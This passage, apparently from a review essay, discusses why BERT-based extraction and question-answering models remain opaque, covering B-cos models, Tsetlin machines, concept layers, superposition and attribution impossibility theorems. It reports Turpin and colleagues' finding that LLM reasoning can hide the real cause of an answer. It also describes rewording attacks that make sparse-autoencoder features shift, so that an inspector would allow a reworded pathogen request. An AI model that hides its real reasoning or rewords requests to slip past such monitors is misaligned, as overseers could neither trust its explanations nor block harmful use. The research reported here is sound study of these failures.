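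Even a labelled feature may not mean what its label suggests. Replacing the words in the statements with random ones still gave a Spouse score of 56.4, 3.5 points higher than using no statements.

### An exact sum of token contributions

Wang and colleagues' B-cos models use the whole text but change the calculations inside BERT. For a given input, one can write the output of an ordinary network approximately as

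$$f(x)=W(x)x+b(x)$$

where both the weights $W(x)$ and the remainder $b(x)$ depend on the input. The remainder doesn't belong to any token, so the tokens' contributions don't add up to the output. Wang and colleagues get rid of it by removing the bias terms, which are constants that the layers add. They also replace each ordinary linear calculation with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat{w}^{\top}x\,|\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

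where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. Take $\hat{w}=(1,0)$ and the inputs $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$. Both have a dot product of 3 with $\hat{w}$, but the cosine is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With $B=1.5$, the outputs are therefore 3 and 2.3. A larger $B$ reduces the response to inputs that match the weights only partly, which pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

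After these changes, the score for a label is exactly the sum of the tokens' contributions. Wang and colleagues convert an ordinary pre-trained BERT and then fine-tune it on the task. Calculating the explanations is at least nine times faster than with the other strong methods they measured.

On IMDb film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, so the error rate rose from about 6% to 10%. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.6%. More pre-training after the conversion raised IMDb accuracy to 91.8%. The tests covered only whole-text classification, so the effect on accuracy in extraction and question answering is unknown.

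B-cos explanations did well on deletion tests. On IMDb, removing the highest-scoring tokens lowered the label's probability by 75 points on average, compared with 58 for the best method applied to ordinary BERT. In another test, Wang and colleagues joined two texts with different labels and measured how much of the positive score for each label fell on the text with that label. B-cos scored 77.6 on HateXplain, compared with 67.2 for the best method on ordinary BERT, but on IMDb it scored 70.3, slightly below the 71.3 of a method based on Shapley values. Wang and colleagues' claim that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful is therefore a little too strong.

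The sum is exact, but other exact sums are possible. In the earlier example of $f(x,y)=xy$ with the input $(2,3)$, the weights $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both produce 6, but the first set gives all the credit to $x$ and the second gives it all to $y$. Inside each attention head, B-cos treats the attention weights as fixed and credits the tokens whose values the head averages, so a word that makes a head attend to "awful" gets no credit for doing so. Changing a word can also change all of $W(x)$, so the contributions for one text don't show how the model would respond to an edited version.

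Converting BERT into a more readable B-cos model can also make it more biased. Of the HateXplain test posts that contain "black", 49% have the positive label. Ordinary BERT gave this label to 53% of them, while B-cos BERT gave it to 57% with $B=1.5$ and 74% with $B=2.5$. The B-cos explanations may help a developer notice this bias.

### Clauses that a person can check

A Tsetlin machine records which words occur in a text, instead of using word vectors, and learns clauses such as "basketball AND winning AND team AND olympic". This clause is true if the text contains all four words. Some clauses also require a word to be absent. Each true clause votes for or against a label. Each clause has a counter for every word, which goes up or down during training, and the clause includes the word if its counter ends in the upper half of its range.

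Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clusters are All You Need*, combined this design with BERT. They used BERT's vectors to sort news articles into 200 clusters and trained a Tsetlin machine to recognise them, which gave them a list of typical words for each cluster. For a new text, BERT chooses a cluster, and the program adds that cluster's words to the text's own words. A second Tsetlin machine then predicts the topic. These are the accuracies on five topic datasets, in percent:

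| Model | AG News | NYT | DBpedia | R8 | R52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 89.6 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| Tsetlin machine | 88.3 | 88.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 84.6 |
| Tsetlin machine with BERT-large clusters | 94.8 | 93.7 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 95.3 |
| BERT-large | 95.7 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 94.3 |

With the clusters, the Tsetlin machine came within about a point of BERT-large on four datasets and did better on R52. Gao and colleagues took some of the BERT scores from other papers, so small differences don't mean much. Topic classification also suits this method, because individual words are strong evidence of a topic. A list of the words in a passage wouldn't be enough for extractive question answering, since it can't distinguish the three occurrences of "detention".

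Most of the improvement came from a step that people can't read, in which BERT chooses a cluster of words to add to the text. On AG News, adding the clusters closed nearly 90% of the gap between the plain Tsetlin machine and BERT-large. In one example, the cluster adds "basketball", "winning" and "olympic" to a sentence about a soccer team's victory. A clause might then classify the sentence as sport because it contains "basketball". That explanation would accurately describe the Tsetlin machine's calculation, but the user wouldn't find the word in the original sentence or learn why BERT chose that cluster.

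### Named concepts in a larger model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested whether the cost of readability grows with a model's size. They work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a text generator with 8 billion parameters. A concept layer sits between its Transformer and its output layer. In simplified form, it divides a hidden state $h$ into named concepts and a remainder $r$:

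$$h=\sum_k c_k e_k+r,\qquad \ell_y=\sum_k c_k\,e_k^{\top}w_y+r^{\top}w_y$$

Here $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $e_k$ is its direction, and $w_y$ is the output vector for token $y$. The token's score $\ell_y$ is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. If a concept for sport has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength raises the score of "goal" by 1.5, the concept contributes 3 to that score. A developer can also change the output by raising or lowering $c_k$.

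To train the model, Madsen and colleagues compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens with them. They then trained models with and without the concept layer, over a range of up to about 1,000-fold in computing power. They report that the layer carried a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Comparing models with and without the layer gives better evidence of the penalty, because the open models differ from Steerling-8B in other ways too. All these results come from the developer.

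The training also addresses the objection that deletion tests give a model unfamiliar text. BERT would find a text with many masks unfamiliar, but Steerling-8B learns to fill in texts with anything from a few to all of their tokens masked. The concept layer shows a user that a concept raised a token's score, but it doesn't explain how the ordinary Transformer layers before it detected that concept. An encoder for question answering would probably also need concepts for how a passage relates to a question, which may be harder to name and label than topics.

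### Models that write out their reasons

LLMs can perform all these tasks and explain their answers in words, so replacing the encoder with an LLM might seem the simplest solution. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested such explanations on 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. Three LLMs answered the questions. GPT-5-mini then predicted each LLM's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of its answer to the first. These are the gains in exact match from adding the explanation, in percentage points:

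| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential text, rewritten by an LLM | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Rewriting the influential text as a fluent explanation removed most of its benefit, and reasons written after the answer helped little. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped most. The reasoning may have helped because it revealed how the LLM worked, or only because it gave GPT-5-mini useful information about the passage.

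To separate these possibilities, the researchers also used one LLM's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two LLMs' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the LLM wouldn't give an answer, but the same reasoning would have helped it predict any competent model's response.

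The remaining 6 points may reflect something specific to Llama, but that doesn't make the reasoning faithful, because it could reveal a model's habits without having led to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2023 by giving LLMs example questions whose right answer was always option A. This made the LLMs more likely to choose A, but the pattern didn't appear in their written reasoning.

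An 8-billion-parameter LLM is also a Transformer, with about 70 times as many weights as BERT-base, so it is no easier to inspect. If it writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. But the LLM still has access to the whole passage when it answers, so unlike the predictor that Lei and colleagues built, it can use information that its explanation leaves out.

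## Why does opacity persist when performance is so high?

BERT-based models became very good at extraction and question answering before anyone could explain in detail how they do it, and years of research have produced only a partial explanation. Researchers have suggested causes for this opacity ranging from the way people rank models to mathematical limits on explanations. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and most of them would apply to any large network.

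### Training and ranking by output

Fine-tuning on SQuAD adjusts BERT's weights to make the right start and end positions more probable. If the answer starts at token $s$ and ends at token $e$, training lowers

$$-\log P_{\text{start}}(s)-\log P_{\text{end}}(e)$$

This formula doesn't depend on how the network computes the two probabilities, so training doesn't favour a readable computation over an unreadable one. That explains only why opacity is possible. BiDAF was also trained only to predict the right span, but it was easier to inspect because its designers gave each layer a specific function.

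Leaderboards may explain why developers moved away from such designs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, borrow the idea of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank. People who use models care about accuracy, but also about cost, robustness and fairness. Suppose an LSTM scores 81% on some task and the best BERT-based model scores 92%. A small, cheap model that scored 85% would suit many users, but few people would build it because it wouldn't top the leaderboard.

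Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument extends easily to interpretability, though they don't discuss it. The B-cos version of BERT gives exact word contributions but lost about four points of accuracy on film reviews, so it would rank lower on a leaderboard that scores only accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that leaderboards should not get too much of the blame. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that researchers built DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, although no leaderboard rewarded them for it. Lower running costs were enough of an incentive. They suggest that leaderboards publish figures such as model size and energy use next to the scores, so that users can make their own rankings. A column for interpretability would be hard to add because interpretability has no agreed unit. Saha and colleagues say that methods for evaluating explanations are still immature.

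The case against leaderboards is therefore reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly, at least for interpretability. Incentives also can't be the whole cause, because even researchers who set out to build readable text models often got much of their accuracy from an unreadable step inside an ordinary BERT.

### Too many numbers

Full access to a BERT model isn't enough to understand it, partly because the model computes too many values for a person to inspect. For a 384-token SQuAD input, BERT-base produces about 21 million attention weights, which would take about eight months to read at one per second without a break. Its feed-forward networks add another 14 million activations. "On Identifiability in Transformers" also showed that many of the attention weights could be different without changing the output.

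Size makes a model opaque mainly when the model has no known structure that would let people skip most of it. A table of known words for entity recognition could have millions of rows and still be readable, because a person only needs the row for the word in question. With BERT, nobody knows in advance which numbers they can ignore. Removing 40% of the heads, which Michel and colleagues found harmless on one task, would still leave nearly 13 million attention weights per question. BiDAF was far smaller than BERT, but it wasn't transparent either.

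### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is the most specific proposal about why this structure is hard to find. A network is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features have to share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in tiny networks trained on artificial data. One of these networks had to squeeze five features $x$ into two numbers $h$ and then recover all five:

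$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important of the five, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

A calculation shows why it matters how rarely the features are active. Suppose features A to E have directions of length 1 that are 72° apart, and $b$ is −0.31 for each. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction, adding $b$ and applying ReLU:

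| Feature | Dot product, only A active | Recovered | Dot product, A and C active | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

If only A is active, the network recovers only A. If A and C are both active, it misses both and recovers B, which is inactive. When each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more coincide in only 8% of inputs, so the network gains more from storing all five than it loses from these errors. When each is active half of the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs, and the gain no longer outweighs the loss.

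A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hidden state in BERT could therefore hold far more than 768 features with little interference, as long as few are active at once. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated features.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in their toy networks, but they call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers represented many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to a single feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis. The evidence for BERT is indirect. Some neurons' apparent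 theme changes with the dataset, as expected under superposition, but a neuron that responds to one broad pattern would look the same.

Elhage and colleagues also explain why the individual numbers in a hidden state may mean nothing even without superposition. If we rotated all of a network's hidden states in the same way and adjusted the weights applied to them to undo the rotation, the network would produce the same outputs, but every number in its hidden states would be different. So no set of 768 axes is the natural one for interpreting the hidden states. The argument holds only approximately for BERT, because its rescaling step treats each of the 768 numbers separately. It doesn't apply to the neurons in the feed-forward networks, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron by itself.

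### A hundred BERTs

A correct explanation of one BERT model may not apply to another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the output head and the order of the training examples.

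On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set in which shortcuts such as word overlap lead to wrong answers. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. These are some of the accuracies on examples where word overlap is misleading:

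| Type of example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase with a preposition | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Whether BERT uses word order to tell who visited whom depends on the copy. Some of the 100 copies mostly ignored word order and others used it much of the time, but this difference didn't show in their MNLI scores. All of them failed on passives, however, and their HANS scores were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories. An explanation of why BERT fails on passives might therefore apply to all 100 copies.

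The differences also appear in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 models, which found that those that did better on HANS lie in separate "basins" from those that relied on word overlap. Two models lie in the same basin if a path between their weights avoids much worse models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions and that which one it reaches depends on chance. This is a conjecture, though the separate basins fit it well.

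Chance in fine-tuning affects the quality of some models more than others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. With unlimited test examples, these figures would fall to an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. Some copies of BERT-large were therefore better than others, while the copies of BERT-base were about equally good overall, and most of the differences in their scores came from which examples happened to be in the test set.

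All these experiments began with the same pre-trained weights. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pre-training and released 25 versions of BERT-base, each with different starting weights and a different order of training text. They warn that most published findings about BERT come from a few public sets of weights and may not apply to BERT in general. The original BERT did worse than their versions on SQuAD but better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions, although small differences in training may explain part of this. Each version took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's chips, which helps explain why few researchers check their findings this way.

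An attention head's position in the network means little outside one set of trained weights. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, would not change the model's output. Another version of BERT might therefore link direct objects to verbs in a different head, or across several heads.

Sellam and colleagues propose a statistical method for making claims about BERT in general. It randomly samples both the models and the test examples, with replacement, and measures how much a result varies between samples. A finding that holds for most of the 25 versions probably comes from BERT's design and training.

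Variation between training runs limits general claims about BERT-based models, but it doesn't rule out explaining a single model. A job applicant who disputes a decision wants to know about the model that processed her application, and that model's weights are fixed. McCoy and colleagues studied sentence inference, so the variation could be larger or smaller in extraction and question answering.

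### What attribution scores can't guarantee

SQuAD comes with reference answers, but nobody can write a reference explanation of how a model found them, so developers can't train or select explanation methods against a known right answer. Some questions about a model do have checkable answers, such as how the output changes when one input changes slightly. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer this question.

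Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

The theorem assumes first that each input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of changes the user is asking about. Second, it assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second assumption.

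An example with a single input shows how the proof works. Take these two models, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

$$f_A(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le 1\\ x-1 & x>1\end{cases}\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 1\\ 3-x & x>1\end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, 2. With only one input, completeness forces the score to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both. But raising the input from 2 to 2.1 raises the output of $f_A$ to 1.1 and lowers the output of $f_B$ to 0.9. A user who sees only the score can't tell whether raising the input will raise or lower the output.

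Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two behaviours one might want to tell apart. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the scores whether raising an input will raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of being right in the worst case among models where the output falls, and specificity the same for models where it rises. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

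A coin toss gets 0.5 on each, and always answering "it falls" gets 1 and 0. No rule based only on the scores can get a total above 1.

The theorem has several important exceptions. For a linear model, most attribution methods recover the behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the plain gradient gives the right answer, as it does here, with +1 for $f_A$ and −1 for $f_B$. And a user can always run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. Suppose one input can change by up to $\delta$, the user cares about changes in output of at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. With $n$ runs at random points, the chance of detecting that the output depends on the input is at least

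$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance. Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs that can all change together, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At the same rate, 20 inputs would take about 200 million. Testing one suspected cue therefore takes few runs, but testing every combination of words in a sentence isn't feasible without knowing more about the model, because their method is already close to the best possible in the worst case.

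The experiments used tabular data and images, not text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and methods based on the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

This can be compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues that rules based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted a RoBERTa model's behaviour better than always choosing the more common outcome. The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, while Ye and colleagues tested one trained model with rules and thresholds suited to each type of question. Attribution scores can contain useful information about a particular model, but a user can't count on that without checking.

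The theorem also fits text imperfectly. People want to know what happens if "documentary" becomes "romance", which is a jump from one word vector to another rather than a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for inputs that take discrete values, provided there are enough of them. The proof gives good reason for caution about heatmaps of BERT, but doesn't rule out other kinds of explanation.

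### Explanations read from a stand-in

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal steps, has a related problem. Researchers often can't read the model directly, so they explain it using the features of a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A transcoder imitates the output of a feed-forward network.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a stand-in's explanation survives rewording. They compared its 20 most active features before and after an attack that swapped words for dictionary synonyms or had a language model rephrase the sentence. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed from the biological sense of "culture" to workplace culture. An inspector who relied on these features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

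For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing a single word with a dictionary synonym left about 11 of the 20 features in place, averaged over the layers, and a full rephrasing left about 5. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B was much more stable, keeping about 17 features after a single-word change and 14 after a rephrasing. Some of the feature changes may accurately reflect changes in the model's own computation. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes, and a synonym doesn't always mean the same thing in context.

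To separate the stand-in's errors from the model's, Ladner and Althoff measured how far apart the two can get. For a sparse autoencoder, they looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|H-\text{SAE}(H)\|_\infty\le\delta$$

for every hidden state $H$ in a region around the original sentence. The left side is the largest error in any single number. They used software that can prove such limits for a whole region, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tries. The errors grew in later layers of GPT-2, where Ladner and Althoff think they may be too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining the autoencoder with this measure in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90% in the layer they tested. But even then, they could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay active.

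These guarantees are stricter than a user may need, since the region also contains vectors that no real sentence would produce. All five models tested generate text, so the figures are not direct evidence about BERT. The problem doesn't affect experiments that change the original model, such as switching off a head. But it is serious for anyone who explains an encoder by naming its sparse features, because the features belong to a separate network.

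### What is different about encoders

Most of the causes discussed so far are not specific to encoders. Text generators also learn from their outputs, appear on leaderboards, have far more parameters and may store features in superposition. The theorem on attribution applies to neural networks in general.

BERT has a few difficulties of its own. For example, information can move in both directions through its input, whereas in a generator like GPT-2 it cannot move from a later word to an earlier one. With 384 tokens, this restriction roughly halves the number of attention weights a researcher must consider in each GPT-2 head, to 73,920.

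Generative models are also easier to interpret at intermediate layers. Researchers often pass a middle layer's hidden state directly to the output layer to see which word the model would choose at that point, a technique called the logit lens. This gives explanations in words, though Saphra and Wiegreffe note that critics consider them largely incomplete. Applied to a question-answering encoder, the same technique gives only a start score and an end score for each token. Developers also fine-tune a separate copy of BERT for every task, so a finding about one copy may not hold for another.

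In other ways BERT is easier to study. It is small by current standards and produces its whole answer in a single pass, whereas a generator may need hundreds of passes to write one paragraph.

Researchers' attention has probably also moved towards generators, though the evidence is indirect. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the mechanistic interpretability community began with image models and turned to language around 2021, when GPT-style models were attracting the most excitement. They add that popular guides for newcomers often start with papers from 2021 or 2022, omitting most of the classic BERT studies, and that newer researchers often reinvent older methods. But the move they describe is from images to text, which doesn't show that researchers moved away from encoders. A shift of attention also can't explain why BERT was opaque in 2019 and 2020, when it was one of the most studied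 models in the field.

### Is the opacity overstated?

Researchers have learned too much about BERT for it to be a black box in the strict sense. Sellam and colleagues mention thousands of papers that report on some aspect of its performance, and by 2020 Anna Rogers and colleagues had enough material to survey how it works. Researchers know that some attention heads follow grammatical relations, that grammar is easier to find in the lower layers, and that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper ones.

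Whether BERT counts as opaque also depends on what someone wants to know about it. A developer can test whether a model prefers answers from the first sentence by moving sentences around, and can train a probe to test whether the hidden states contain entity types. But a developer who asks which steps led from "UK" in the question to "detention" in the answer won't get a full account.

The standard for a readable model also varies. Saha and colleagues cite an argument that even k-means, a simple method that groups data points by their distance from a few centres, is opaque. The boundary between two groups depends on a combination of all the features, so no single feature explains it. By that standard almost every model is opaque, and BERT's opacity would be unremarkable.

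An explanation can be useful without being complete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that people usually explain an event by naming only its most immediate causes, and that a full list would be a burden. A simplified account of a network can still be faithful if its steps correspond to real steps inside the model, so it doesn't have to cover all 21 million attention weights. But the problem remains for the detention question, because nobody has yet shown that such an account is true of the model.

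Partial knowledge has still been useful. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) used a citation network of 185,384 papers and a survey of 138 people to study how interpretability and analysis research affects the rest of natural language processing. Most citations of this research came from papers on other topics. Among respondents who work on other topics, 60% said it gave them ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can do. They also found many new methods that build on findings from this research.

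The survey defines this research broadly and includes studies of models' behaviour and limitations. Jia and Liang's addition of misleading sentences to SQuAD would count, and it led to more robust training, but nobody had to look inside a model for that. The survey therefore shows that analysis helps, but not how much of the help comes from understanding a model's internal steps. People who like such research may also have been more likely to respond.

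Most respondents to a survey by Mosbach and colleagues thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without interpretability research. The most influential papers on other topics cited this research but were not driven by it, and 31% of respondents considered it unimportant for engineering large language models. If developers can keep raising scores without knowing how a model works, high performance does not show that anyone understands it. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better, or that outsiders mostly read its best papers.
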